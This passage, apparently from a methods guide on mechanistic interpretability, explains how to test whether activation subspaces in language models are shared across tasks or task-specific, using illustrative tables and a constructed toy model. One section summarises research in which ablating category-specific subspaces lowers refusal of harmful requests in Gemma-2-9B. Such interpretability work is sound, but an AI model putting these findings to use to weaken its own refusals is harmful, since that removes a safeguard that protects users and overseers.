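The test concepts were not used to fit Q, so a good fit on them can't come from memorization. An orthogonal map also preserves all distances and angles, so it can succeed only if the concepts have roughly the same arrangement in both contexts. But the directions that represent each variable may still differ between contexts. For example, if one context represents size on the first axis and animacy on the second, and the other does the reverse, an orthogonal map aligns them perfectly. A later layer that always reads the first axis would then receive size in one context and animacy in the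 other. To treat the two contexts alike, the model would need a way to adjust to the context.

Part of the map only converts between the arbitrary axes chosen for each subspace. Adding the difference in the original activation space, as h + VVᵀ(h_moon − h_raisin), avoids this conversion. If that works as well as the version with Q, the contexts share their coordinates as well as their arrangement. If only the version with Q works, "the same representation" means the same up to a rotation.

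A successful map is also stronger evidence when the variable has more values. With only two values, such as "yes" and "no", a rotation and a change of scale can always align the codes of any two tasks. With hundreds of concepts, success on held-out ones is informative.

The results of Xu and colleagues are better evidence that the subspace is stable within a task than that different tasks share it. They found a similar pattern in four other tasks, including antonyms and capitals, but each transfer was between sets of examples for the same task. The subspace for Llama-3.1 70B also has about 1,180 dimensions out of 8,192. That may be reasonable for distinguishing more than a thousand concepts, but it is many more than a few shared coordinates.

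### One kind of value in two places

The comparison task shows why a model might represent the same kind of quantity along different directions. Before Qwen compares two numbers, an attention head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. Hindupur and colleagues describe the relevant part of the resulting activation as

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ increase with them. The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08. If both numbers used the same direction and the same function, the activation would contain only a sum, which is the same for 60 and 10 as for 10 and 60. The model could then not tell which number came first.

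A subspace for the first number therefore shouldn't control the second, even though both are magnitudes. If the donor changes only the second number, the two runs have the same component along v₁ in this description, so copying it does nothing. Hindupur and colleagues use this as a control in a version with three numbers, testing each direction in cases where its number doesn't change.

By layer 15, the model has computed which number is larger. The researchers fitted one direction there using prompts that differ in the first number and another using prompts that differ in the second, then tested each direction on both sets. This is a small version of the transfer test, within a single task and template. A direction that carries the result of the comparison should work on both sets, while one that carries only one of the numbers should fail on the set where the other number varies. Success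 would show that the model represents the result the same way whichever number changed, but not that it uses the same direction for other comparisons, such as those between dates or prices.

The study also shows why researchers should check what a causal direction represents. They used DAS to look for a direction encoding the second number's size at that number's position in layer 13, but the direction it found partly encoded which number was larger. In their training pairs, changing the number also changed the outcome, so both kinds of direction could reduce the training loss. They used the leading principal component instead. Plotting the coordinate against each candidate variable, as they did, is a simple way to detect this kind of mix-up.

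### Holding out the wording

A direction can control the answer and still track the template. Suppose that in every training prompt the relevant noun comes second. A subspace that represents "use the second noun" will pass an interchange test in any task with that template. If a reworded prompt puts the relevant noun first, the same interchange will select the wrong noun. Each transfer test therefore needs a version with new wording and another with both a new task and new wording. These made-up results are percentages of the effect of whole-state patching:

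| What the subspace carries | Same task, same template | Same task, new template | New task, same template | New task, new template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared variable | 95 | 91 | 88 | 84 |
| A variable tied to the template | 95 | 20 | 88 | 18 |
| A variable tied to the task | 95 | 91 | 12 | 10 |

Without the two columns for new templates, the first two rows would look the same.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* includes one causal test of this kind. In Qwen2.5-3B, a router trained on the standard painting sentence also worked with "shows", "depicts" and "according to". The model gave the predicted color in 98 to 100 percent of cases and never gave the donor's color. For the other types, the evidence on rewording comes from classifiers. With four wordings per type, a classifier identified the alternative color 69 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.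 This shows that a classifier can detect the color under different wordings, but not that the same router selects it.

Tang and colleagues compared three prompt formats, but they measured the similarity of activations instead of interchanging them. Between formats, cosine similarity was 0.98 in the learned subspace, 0.89 overall and 0.79 in the complement. The subspace is therefore unlikely to mostly encode format. However, the formats used the same entities and answers, so a subspace that carried only the answer word would also score high. Copying the subspace from a question into a symbolic prompt about a different entity would be a better test.

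### When transfer fails

A failed transfer is hard to interpret if the subspace is unreliable in its own task. When Hindupur and colleagues trained a direction on 16 examples, it worked on all of them but on only 69 percent of held-out examples, so they trained on 128 instead. Even then, two training runs for three-digit numbers gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82. We can't reasonably expect a subspace to have a larger effect in another task than its average effect, over several fits, on new examples from its own task.

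Transfer may also fail because the test uses the wrong layer or token position. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, copying the whole activation had almost no effect up to layer 14, and its effect rose steeply only after layer 21. If the model has computed one task's variable by layer 18 but another's only by layer 24, a subspace from layer 18 can't control the second task, even if the model eventually encodes both variables the same way. In the comparison task, information about the first number's size moves from one token to another between layers 13 and 14. The researcher should therefore find the layers and positions where each task's own subspace works, and test transfer where both work.

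If transfer still fails there, the tasks may represent the same variable in rotated coordinates. Fitting an orthogonal map on some values and testing it on others can show whether they do, if the variable has enough values.

If neither a different site nor a rotation helps, the variables most likely differ. The study of mental spaces found a possible example when it compared present beliefs with past ones, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue." Each router worked perfectly on its own kind of belief and not at all on the other, and the two routers were nearly perpendicular. But at the token where the model stores the color, a subspace trained on one kind of belief transferred to the other at 90 percent, compared with 3 percent for a random subspace. The model seems to store the color the same way for both kinds of belief but use different signals to select it.

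Training may have exaggerated the difference between the routers, because teaching the model to choose one kind of belief over the other favors directions on which the two differ. The result is still evidence against a single router for every type of situation. The simple types appear to share much of their routing, at least in models with about 3 billion parameters, but in the larger models tested here, a combination such as a past belief had its own router.

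## Telling general machinery from task-specific parts

The models with separate routers for present and past beliefs still stored the color in much the same way for both. One part of an activation can therefore serve several tasks while another serves only one. A researcher tells these parts apart by removing each in turn and measuring the effect on every task.

### A table of parts by tasks

1. Fit one subspace on all the tasks and another on each task alone. Let the columns of S and Uₜ be their orthonormal bases.

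2. Take the shared subspace out of each task's own subspace by computing (I − SSᵀ)Uₜ. The columns of the result span the task residual.

3. Fit a subspace to each group of related tasks, such as the arithmetic ones, and take S out of it in the same way. Then take the group's subspace out of its members' residuals.

4. Remove each part separately by mean ablation and run every task on new prompts. Also measure how much the next-token loss rises on unrelated text, such as news articles.

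5. Repeat step 4 with a control of matched energy for each part.

Tasks have different chance levels, so raw drops in accuracy aren't comparable. The damage that part p does to task t is

D(p, t) = (A_control − A_ablated) / (A_intact − A_chance),

where each A is an accuracy on task t. If accuracy is 90 percent intact, 88 under the control and 36 after the ablation, and chance is 25, the damage is 52/65, or 80 percent. Here is a made-up table of such values, in percent:

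| Part removed | Addition | Subtraction | Antonyms | Capitals | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | 80 | 76 | 72 | 84 | 1.90 |
| Arithmetic subspace | 70 | 66 | 4 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Addition residual | 45 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Subtraction residual | 5 | 40 | 2 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Antonym residual | 32 | 30 | 36 | 34 | 0.40 |
| Capitals residual | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.00 |

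Removing the shared subspace worsens performance on all four tasks and on ordinary text prediction, which indicates that the subspace is general machinery. If the loss on unrelated text had stayed the same, the subspace might hold a variable that all four tasks need, and we could test this with an interchange intervention. The arithmetic subspace is shared more narrowly, and the addition and subtraction residuals are specific to their tasks.

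Removing the antonym residual damages all four tasks about equally, although the residual comes from a subspace fitted to antonyms alone. It probably contains general machinery that the estimate of the shared subspace missed, for example because the estimate's rank was too low. Removing the capitals residual does almost no damage, so the model may not use it or may have another copy of what it contains.

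Shao and colleagues mostly removed only the shared subspace, which fills in just the top row. That row can show general damage but not what each task adds.

### A specificity score

A residual's specificity score is the damage it does to its own task minus the larger of two averages: the damage it does to the other tasks, and the damage the other residuals do to its task.

| Residual | Damage to own task | Its average damage to other tasks | Average damage to its task from other residuals | Score |
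|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 45 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| Subtraction | 40 | 4 | 13 | 27 |
| Antonyms | 36 | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| Capitals | 3 | 3 | 14 | −11 |

Both averages are necessary. Some tasks are fragile, so almost any change to the activation harms them more than it harms other tasks. Comparing different residuals on the same task corrects for this. But that comparison alone would give the antonym residual 36 − 3 = 33, slightly more than the addition residual, because the antonym residual does unusual damage on every task.

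For a part that serves a group of tasks, the equivalent score is the average damage to tasks in the group minus the average damage to tasks outside it. The arithmetic subspace scores 68 − 3 = 65.

If removing either of two parts reduces accuracy to chance, both get a damage score of 100 percent, even if one matters much more. Removing only a fraction of each part, or measuring the log probability of the correct answer, can reveal the difference. Researchers should also resample the prompts to estimate the uncertainty of each score.

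### Circuits for six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied a similar test to circuits, the sets of model parts that a behavior depends on. The study used five models and six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, looking up an object's color, and two sets of science questions. For each model and prompt, it estimated how much every part affected the correct answer and selected the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts.

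The study compared the accuracy a task lost without its own circuit with the average it lost without another task's circuit. It calls the difference the specificity gap. The table gives results for two methods of estimating a part's effect:

| | Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
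| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 and 5.4 | 29.4 and 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent within a task, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation changed the gaps only slightly, to 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for blocks.

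A floor effect could explain the smallest gap. With the first method, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the circuits in the two Gemma models, and a model without many of its MLP blocks may fail at any task. But the study also tested smaller sets by splitting each pair of circuits into shared components and components found in only one circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one circuit generally harmed other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task. For addition, though, removing these components reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition itself and 25 percent on the other tasks.

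The choice of method also affected the circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from the first method. Some of the apparent sharing between tasks may therefore reflect which components the method tends to select. The same could happen with subspaces, so the table is worth repeating with a second estimator.

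Components' lack of specificity doesn't directly imply that subspaces lack it too. Suppose an MLP block writes one direction that only addition uses and another that only antonyms use. Removing the block harms both tasks, although each direction is specific to one. Components that are each specific to one task can also write to the same direction in the residual stream, so that the direction is shared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that its results apply less directly to interventions on directions. The size of the unit still affects specificity, so the researcher should compare parts of similar rank and energy. The researcher should also check that each part stays much the same when refitted on different prompts.

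### General machinery that carries content

A part can have content even if removing it causes damage everywhere. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by Deng, Jin and colleagues, reports a part of this kind in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features are "dense", meaning active on a large share of tokens. Adding a 24-dimensional linear channel alongside the autoencoder reduced the number of dense features by up to 84 percent.

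Removing the component that this channel had absorbed raised next-token cross-entropy by a factor of 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same subspace, raised it by a factor of only 2.8. So removing two subspaces that overlap heavily can have different effects. Outlier dimensions are one possible explanation. If an activation has length 1,000 along some direction, removing a direction 2 degrees away still leaves 1,000 × sin 2°, or about 35, which can be large compared with the other coordinates.

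The factor of 7.5 probably also includes damage from abnormal activations. Gemma-2-2B chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a cross-entropy of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. The intact model's loss on ordinary text is likely above 1.7, and 7.5 times that is worse than uniform guessing. Losing information would make the model's predictions less certain, but a loss that high requires it to give high probability to wrong tokens.

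The component also carried information about the subject of the text. Removing it reduced the accuracy of classifying MMLU questions by topic from 98.7 percent to chance. (A classifier trained on intact activations can also fail because the ablation shifts its inputs, so researchers should retrain it on ablated activations to test whether the information is gone.) The same directions can thus be necessary for predicting any text and still distinguish one text from another.

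Swapping a component's value between runs can separate its general role from its task-specific one. The researcher replaces the value with one from a normal run on the same topic, then with one from a run on a different topic. If the model still predicts text normally after both swaps, but only the second changes answers that depend on the topic, the component is part of the general machinery and also carries the topic.

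### Side effects that run one way

Removing the subspace for one behavior sometimes changes a second behavior, while removing the second behavior's subspace hardly affects the first. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied this mainly with different categories of harmful requests. For each category, they ran the requests once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies. They used the top two principal components of the differences between the paired activations to define a rank-2 subspace. They set the activations' components in that subspace to zero and measured the change in the log probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY".

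These are some of their results for Gemma-2-9B, eight layers before the output. Positive numbers mean more refusal.

| Subspace removed | Disinformation requests | Sexual requests | Violence requests | Cybercrime requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | +0.56 | +0.58 | +0.49 | +0.61 |
| Sexual content | −3.74 | −4.23 | −3.89 | −3.76 |
| Violence | −2.53 | −2.65 | −2.49 | −2.92 |
| Cybercrime | −1.49 | −1.56 | −1.24 | −1.33 |

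Removing the subspace for sexual content made the model much less likely to refuse disinformation requests, but removing the disinformation subspace slightly increased refusal of requests for sexual content. Sharma and colleagues call behaviors with wide effects "upstream control points".

The table supports a simpler interpretation, because the numbers within each row are nearly the same. The subspace for sexual content seems to contain more of the general decision between refusing and complying, so removing it shifts that decision for every request. The asymmetry would then reflect a difference in strength between the two subspaces, and one behavior needn't influence another. Zero ablation could also cause a uniform shift by removing the subspace's average level, which mean ablation would leave in place.

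The numbers also show why the specificity score needs both averages. The subspace for sexual content scores only 0.43 because, in absolute value, it affects sexual requests by 4.23 and the other three categories by an average of 3.80. It would look specific if we compared only the effects on sexual requests, since the other three subspaces affect those requests by 1.60 on average, a difference of 2.63.

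In another set of refusal prompts, Sharma and colleagues averaged the effects over the last twelve layers of three models. Removing a category's subspace changed the margin by 3.1 to 5.0 for requests in that category and by 3.0 to 4.7 for requests in other categories. Removing random rank-2 subspaces changed it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The random control shows that the fitted subspaces matter to the decision, but not whether they are specific to a category.

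Specificity also fell as the rank increased. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a subspace's effect on its own category was 1.75 times its average effect on others at rank 1, 1.13 times at rank 2 and 0.82 times at rank 3. However, the rank-1 subspaces affected their own category only half as much as the rank-2 subspaces did.

Overlap between subspaces only weakly predicted side effects. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions most correlated with the refusal decision, the rank correlation between overlap and effect size was 0.46 in Llama-3-8B, 0.31 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. They also argue that subspaces at a smaller angle to the refusal directions have larger side effects. But in their appendix on larger models, they report stronger effects at larger angles in several models, so the angle doesn't reliably predict side effects either.

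These categories are closer to topics within one task than to separate tasks, because every prompt ends in the same choice. The study found similar side effects among sycophancy topics, where sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Measuring how refusal subspaces affect sycophancy, and how sycophancy subspaces affect refusal, would be a stronger test of side effects between behaviors.

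### What the remainder contains

A part left over after the shared subspace is removed isn't necessarily task-specific. The antonym residual in the made-up table is one example, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) provide a real one in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained ten small recurrent networks of 256 units to judge either the motion or the color of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. They then learned an invertible matrix Q that divides the activation into a motion subspace, a color subspace and a remainder. To remove one of these parts, they multiplied the activation by Q, set that part's coordinates to zero and multiplied by Q⁻¹.

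| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Chance is 50 percent, so removing the motion subspace destroyed nearly all of the network's ability on the motion task and about a tenth of its ability on the color task. The color subspace was similarly selective. Removing the remainder destroyed about 40 percent of the network's ability on both tasks, so the remainder contains either something that both tasks use or copies of what each task uses.

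This separation depended on letting the subspaces be non-perpendicular. When Saha and colleagues allowed only rotations, they found almost no selective effects on these two tasks. A small example shows how perpendicular parts can hide a separation. Suppose task A depends on a and task B on b, each +1 or −1, and the activation is

h = a(1, 0) + b(1, 1) = (a + b, b).

Later layers recover a by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, and they read b from the second. If the researcher finds A's direction, (1, 0), and treats the perpendicular remainder as B's part, removing that part sets the second coordinate to zero and leaves (a + b, 0). Task B falls to chance, but later layers now read a + b instead of a. That sum has the right sign half the time and is zero otherwise, so if the model guesses when the sum is zero, accuracy on task A falls to 75 percent. Removing b along its own direction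 gives (a, 0) and leaves task A intact.

The procedure at the start of this section uses perpendicular residuals, so it can make a task-specific part look shared in the same way. If a residual damages several tasks, the researcher can try a decomposition like the one Saha and colleagues used before concluding that the residual is general machinery.

A more flexible map could also create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues checked this with an index equal to the smaller of the two drops on a subspace's own task minus the larger of the two side effects. The learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same singular values and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets. In networks trained on eleven tasks, the best score for task pairs that share a core computation was only 0.052, so the method doesn't separate every pair of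 tasks. These causal results come from small recurrent networks. For language models, Saha and colleagues tested only whether sentences with similar syntax or similar meaning were close together in the corresponding subspace.

The remainder also depends on the threshold for counting directions as shared. When Sharma and colleagues split two categories' subspaces into shared and private parts, they counted directions up to 60 degrees apart as shared and removed the direction halfway between them. At 60 degrees, each original direction is 30 degrees from the removed direction, so a quarter of its squared length (sin² 30°) stays in the private part.

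### Redundancy and compensation

Removing a task-specific part may do no damage because the model has a second copy. Suppose the sum in an addition problem is stored in parts p and q, and the model needs only one. Removing either part alone does no damage, but removing both does 90 percent. The researcher can test pairs of parts and compute

D(p and q) − D(p) − D(q),

which is 90 in this case. A large positive value suggests redundancy. Accuracy can also give a positive value when each removal weakens the correct answer without changing the model's choice, so it's better to repeat the calculation with the log odds of the correct answer.

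In Gemma-2-2B, Deng and colleagues removed 2,048 topic-aligned sparse features and topic classification hardly changed, but removing the 24-dimensional dense component reduced it to chance. Someone who tested only the sparse features might have wrongly concluded that they had nothing to do with topic. Redundancy could also explain why removing the neuron-level circuit for name completion in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* left that task's accuracy unchanged, though the circuit may have contained the wrong neurons.

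Redundancy can also make a general part look task-specific. If two tasks use a part p but only one of them has a backup for it, removing p harms only the task without the backup. Removing p and the backup together would show that both tasks depend on the same information.

In compensation, unlike redundancy, later components change their output in response to the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found this with neurons for judging truth. Researchers can test for it by recording the suspected components' outputs in a normal run, then holding the outputs at those values during the ablation. If the ablation does more damage than it did when the outputs were free to change, those components had been compensating. If it does less, they had been passing some of the damage on.

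### Testing a residual on its own

A task residual needs its own evidence, and three tests complement one another:

1. **Decoding.** Train a classifier to predict the task's variable from the shared subspace alone, then from the shared subspace and the residual together. Any improvement on new items and new wording is information that the residual adds.

2. **Ablation.** Remove the residual, measure every task on new prompts and compute the specificity score.

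3. **Interchange within the task.** Use donors from the same task with different answers, and count how often the answer follows the donor.

| Decoding | Ablation | Interchange | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Harms only this task | Answer follows the donor | A task-specific variable |
| Succeeds | No damage | Answer stays | An unused trace or a redundant copy |
| Adds nothing | Harms only this task | Answer stays | Machinery that this task needs but that doesn't carry its answer |
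| Succeeds | Harms several tasks | Answer follows the donor | A shared variable that the shared subspace missed |

Saha and colleagues found that a variable can be decoded from a direction that has little causal effect on its own. In the motion and color networks, one direction predicted motion strength with an R² of 0.77, and another predicted color with an R² of 0.76. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but removing the larger motion or color subspace nearly eliminated the corresponding ability.

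For the result in the bottom row of the table, the researcher should next use the earlier transfer tests to test the residual on the other tasks. If it controls their answers too, the researcher should add it to the shared subspace and recompute the residuals. If it controls only the answers of the task it came from, the damage to the other tasks probably comes from something else, such as general machinery in the same directions.

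## Combining the tests into a decision, with a worked example

Most of the results described so far fit more than one explanation. The table below adds rank and the specificity score to the predictions in the first section. If the controls have passed, a result in bold is decisive, because none of the other three explanations would produce it. The other results are only suggestive.

| Explanation | Held-out wording | Held-out task | Behavior by rank | Ablation | Interchange | Specificity |
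|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact shared variable | Effect stays | Effect stays if the task needs the variable | Interchange levels off within a few dimensions | Tasks that need the variable fail | **Answer follows the donor's value, across tasks and templates** | High for the group of tasks that need it |
| Shared infrastructure | Effect stays | Effect stays on unrelated tasks too | Accuracy rises slowly as the kept subspace grows | Broad damage, sometimes only when set to zero | **Answer stays, although ablating the same part harms every task** | Near zero |
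| Task-specific structure | Effect stays within its task | Effect disappears | Pooled rank grows with each task | One task changes | Answer or margin changes in one task | **High for one task, with no backup in the others** |
| Lexical artifact | **Effect disappears, but a subspace refitted to the new wording works** | Effect stays only if the template does | Rank depends on the number of templates | Little change in content | Donor's format appears | Near zero |

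The reconstruction share has no column because it can take any value under all four explanations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for leaving it out. The paper sorts evidence into associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single input, and argues that evidence of one kind doesn't justify a claim of the next kind. Showing that a subspace reconstructs activations under new wording establishes only an association, so the wording column is decisive only if the researcher repeats the interchange with the new wording.

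### Mixed verdicts

The researcher should split the subspace where possible and apply the table to each part, but the result for a single part can still be mixed. Shu found that, in all six combinations of model and task, a subspace fitted to one of two attributes captured the other's effect better than the background did. The attributes therefore share directions, although Shu's test with an added vector suggests that how the model uses them depends on the prompt.

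*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports a different mixture in Mamba models, which carry a running state through the text instead of using attention. On a multi-step task in Mamba-1, these were the recovery scores:

| Directions used | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.554 |
| Shared subspace | 0.204 |
| Task's own subspace | 0.211 |
| Random subspace | 0.019 |
| Everything outside the shared subspace | 0.534 |

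The shared subspace works about as well as the task's own subspace, which is evidence that the tasks share it. But the model performs almost as well without it, so most of the useful information is also available in the complement. The complement may contain shared information too, as the paper points out, so this result doesn't show that it is task-specific.

Studies of whole components characterize infrastructure more clearly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B that were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also found an "MLP backbone" running through the full depth of the model, which every task in the study used. Neither result shows how many directions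 the shared components use.

### A constructed model

We invented the following model, so we know what each part does. It performs two tasks, A and B, and its activations have seven coordinates. The coordinates that vary are independent, and each takes its two values equally often.

| Coordinate | Values | Variance in each task | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | −1 or +1 | 1 | Shared variable; its sign is the correct answer |
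| g₁, g₂, g₃ | 2 or 4 | 1 each | Gains that scale the output |
| r_A | −1 or +1 in task A, 0 in task B | 1 in A, 0 in B | Task-specific term |
| r_B | −1 or +1 in task B, 0 in task A | 0 in A, 1 in B | Task-specific term |
| ℓ | −3 or +3 | 9 | Marks which of two templates the prompt uses |

The later layers compute

output = G(2s + r_A + r_B), where G = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/3,

and the model answers "yes" if the output is positive and "no" if it is negative. In either task, only one of the r terms is nonzero, so we can write the output as G(2s + r). Because 2s is larger than r and G is positive, the model always answers correctly. In the additive decomposition from the first section, ℓ is wording, the gains are infrastructure, and their average level of 3 belongs to the mean.

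The total variance in each task is 1 + 3 + 1 + 9 = 14. The template coordinate ℓ accounts for 9/14 of this, or 64 percent, so PCA returns ℓ first even though it has no effect on the output.

If the researcher subtracts each template's mean, ℓ disappears and the variance falls to 5. The four dimensions s, g₁, g₂ and g₃ then reconstruct 4/5, or 80 percent, of the variance in both tasks. Leaving ℓ in would make the result look better, because five dimensions would reconstruct 13/14 of the variance and only 7 percent would be missing instead of 20. Delisle and Tan give a formula for this effect. When a dominant component holds a share w of the variance and the reconstruction captures it almost perfectly, the fraction missing from the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the fraction missing from the total. Here w is 9/14, so the factor is 14/5, or 2.8.

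### Why PCA cannot find the variable

Pooled PCA correctly ranks the four shared dimensions above r_A and r_B, which each have an average variance of ½ across the two tasks. It can't separate the four from one another, because every direction within their subspace has variance 1, so in a finite sample noise determines which directions it returns.

Tang and colleagues prove a related limit. In their idealized model, the data determine the subspace that several tasks share, but only up to rotation, so the individual axes have no special meaning.

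Suppose PCA returns four directions that each mix s and the three gains with weights of +½ or −½. The researcher interchanges the first k of them, using donors with the opposite s and the same gains. Each interchanged direction moves s a quarter of the way to the donor's value. If we count ties as half, the donor's answer appears in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of cases at ranks 0 to 4. Interchanging the s direction alone would give 100 percent at rank 1, so the mixed directions make a one-dimensional variable look four-dimensional.

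In this example, the researcher can find the direction by using labels. The average activations for "yes" and "no" prompts differ by 2 along s and by 0 along every other coordinate. If the researcher keeps only this direction and sets every other coordinate to its mean, accuracy is 100 percent. Setting the other coordinates to zero instead removes the gains, so the model scores "yes" and "no" equally.

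The variances in the constructed model are equal by choice. In trained networks they usually differ, but variance still isn't a reliable guide. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network can represent features with similar computational roles at different strengths because of, for example, which one it learned first.

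### The interventions

The margin in the next table is the output multiplied by s, so it is positive when the answer is correct. The size of a change is the average squared distance it moves the activation. Donors for s and r have the opposite value of the variable being tested, and donors for the gains are random prompts.

| Intervention | Size of change | Output | Correct answers | Average margin |
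|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | G(2s + r) | 100% | 6 |
| Set ℓ to 0 | 9 | G(2s + r) | 100% | 6 |
| Set s to 0 | 1 | Gr | 50% | 0 |
| Set all gains to 0 | 30 | 0 | No preference | 0 |
| Set all gains to their mean, 3 | 3 | 3(2s + r) | 100% | 6 |
| Set one gain to 0 | 10 | Two thirds as large on average | 100% | 4 |
| Set r to 0 | 1 | 2Gs | 100% | 6 |
| Take the gains from a donor | 6 | G′(2s + r) | 100% | 6 |
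| Take s from a donor | 4 | G(−2s + r) | 0% | −6 |
| Take r from a donor | 4 | G(2s − r) | 100% | 6 |

Replacing the shared variable s with its value from a donor flips the answer in both tasks. The donor can come from the other task or use the other template, because a given answer has the same s everywhere. This is the decisive result in the first row of the decision table. Setting s to 0 reduces accuracy to chance, but so does removing the gains, so the ablation alone would only be suggestive.

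Setting all the gains to zero destroys the answer, but setting them to their mean or taking them from any donor leaves every answer unchanged. The answer depends on the gains' usual level but not on their variation, so they are infrastructure. Massive activations behave similarly. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) interprets unchanged perplexity after mean replacement as a sign that these activations work like constant bias terms.

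The gains also show why accuracy can be too coarse. Each gain contributes 2 of the 6 units of margin, and the losses add up when more than one is removed, so the gains are not redundant. Accuracy alone would make them look redundant, because removing one gain changes no answer but removing all three leaves no preference.

Setting a task term r to 0 changes neither accuracy nor the average margin, because r raises the margin on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half. A specificity score based on accuracy would be 0, so the researcher has to measure the absolute change in margin on each prompt, which averages 3 in the term's own task and 0 in the other. Replacing r with a donor's value changes the margin from G to 3G or from 3G to G, but only in the term's own task.

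This last result holds only if the donors come from the task being tested. If the researcher copied r_A from a task A prompt into a task B prompt, the margin in task B would change, because the later layers use both r terms. But r_A is always 0 when the model performs task B, so the change would come from a dormant pathway and would not show that the tasks share a variable.

The template term ℓ has no effect when ablated, and replacing it with the value from a donor wouldn't change the output either. It is constant across prompts from a single template. Although it holds most of the variance, it fits the bottom row of the decision table.

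The size of the change doesn't predict the damage. Setting s to 0 is a change of size 1 and ruins accuracy, whereas removing ℓ is a change nine times as large and has no effect. *Variance Is Not Importance* proposes multiplying a direction's variance by the output's sensitivity to it. If we take sensitivity to be the average squared rate at which the output changes, the products are 37.3 for s, 9.3 for r in its own task, 0.6 for each gain and 0 for ℓ. This ranks s and ℓ correctly, but it makes the gains look almost irrelevant because the product leaves out their means, which the model depends on.

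Testing the four shared dimensions together would hide these differences. Setting all four to zero leaves no preference between the answers, setting them to their mean gives 50 percent accuracy, and swapping in their values from an input with the opposite s flips every answer. From these results, the four dimensions would look like a single four-dimensional compact variable. Separate tests are needed to show that one dimension carries the shared variable and the other three are infrastructure.

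### When the template predicts the answer

Now change one assumption. Suppose every "yes" prompt uses one template and every "no" prompt uses the other, so that ℓ = 3s.

The first failure occurs during estimation. Each template now has only one value of s, so subtracting each template's mean removes s as well as ℓ. The three gains account for 75 percent of the remaining variance, and a researcher who examines only them would conclude that the tasks share only infrastructure.

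A weaker correlation can cause the same problem. If the template matches the answer on 90 percent of prompts, the correlation is 0.8, and subtracting the means leaves s with a variance of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. That is less than the average variance of ½ for r_A and r_B, so PCA ranks both task-specific terms above the shared variable.

If the researcher doesn't subtract the template means, s and ℓ merge into one direction. It has weights in the ratio 1 to 3, and both PCA and the difference of averages return it. On the original prompts, this direction passes every causal test. On new prompts that combine each answer equally often with each template, it doesn't:

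| Test of the merged direction | Original prompts | Balanced prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after ablation | 50% | 75% |
| Answer becomes that of a donor with the opposite answer | 100% | 25% |
| Answer changes when the donor differs only in template | No such pairs exist | 50% |

For example, the activations for a "yes" prompt with s = 1 and a "no" donor with the same template differ by −2 along s and 0 along ℓ. Copying the donor's component along the merged direction changes the prompt's s by only a tenth of that difference, from 1 to 0.8, so the answer stays "yes". If the donor instead has the same answer but ℓ = −3 where the prompt has ℓ = 3, the same copy lowers s from 1 to −0.8 and the answer flips to "no".

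Testing on new wording exposes the problem, but the held-out task doesn't if its templates also match the answers. If the researcher trained the direction on the output, comparing its effect with that of whole-state patching may reveal the problem earlier. Among the directions that combine s and ℓ, the one with the largest effect on the original prompts would shift s by 4.16, whereas copying the whole activation shifts it by 2.

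### What to report

In real models, many reasonable choices can change the conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) planned 18,480 combinations of search objective, ablation method, metric, threshold and other choices for one name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Its reported flip rate, which measures how often such choices change the claim about the circuit, is 0.73. The rate is still 0.57 when the claim leaves out the circuit's size.

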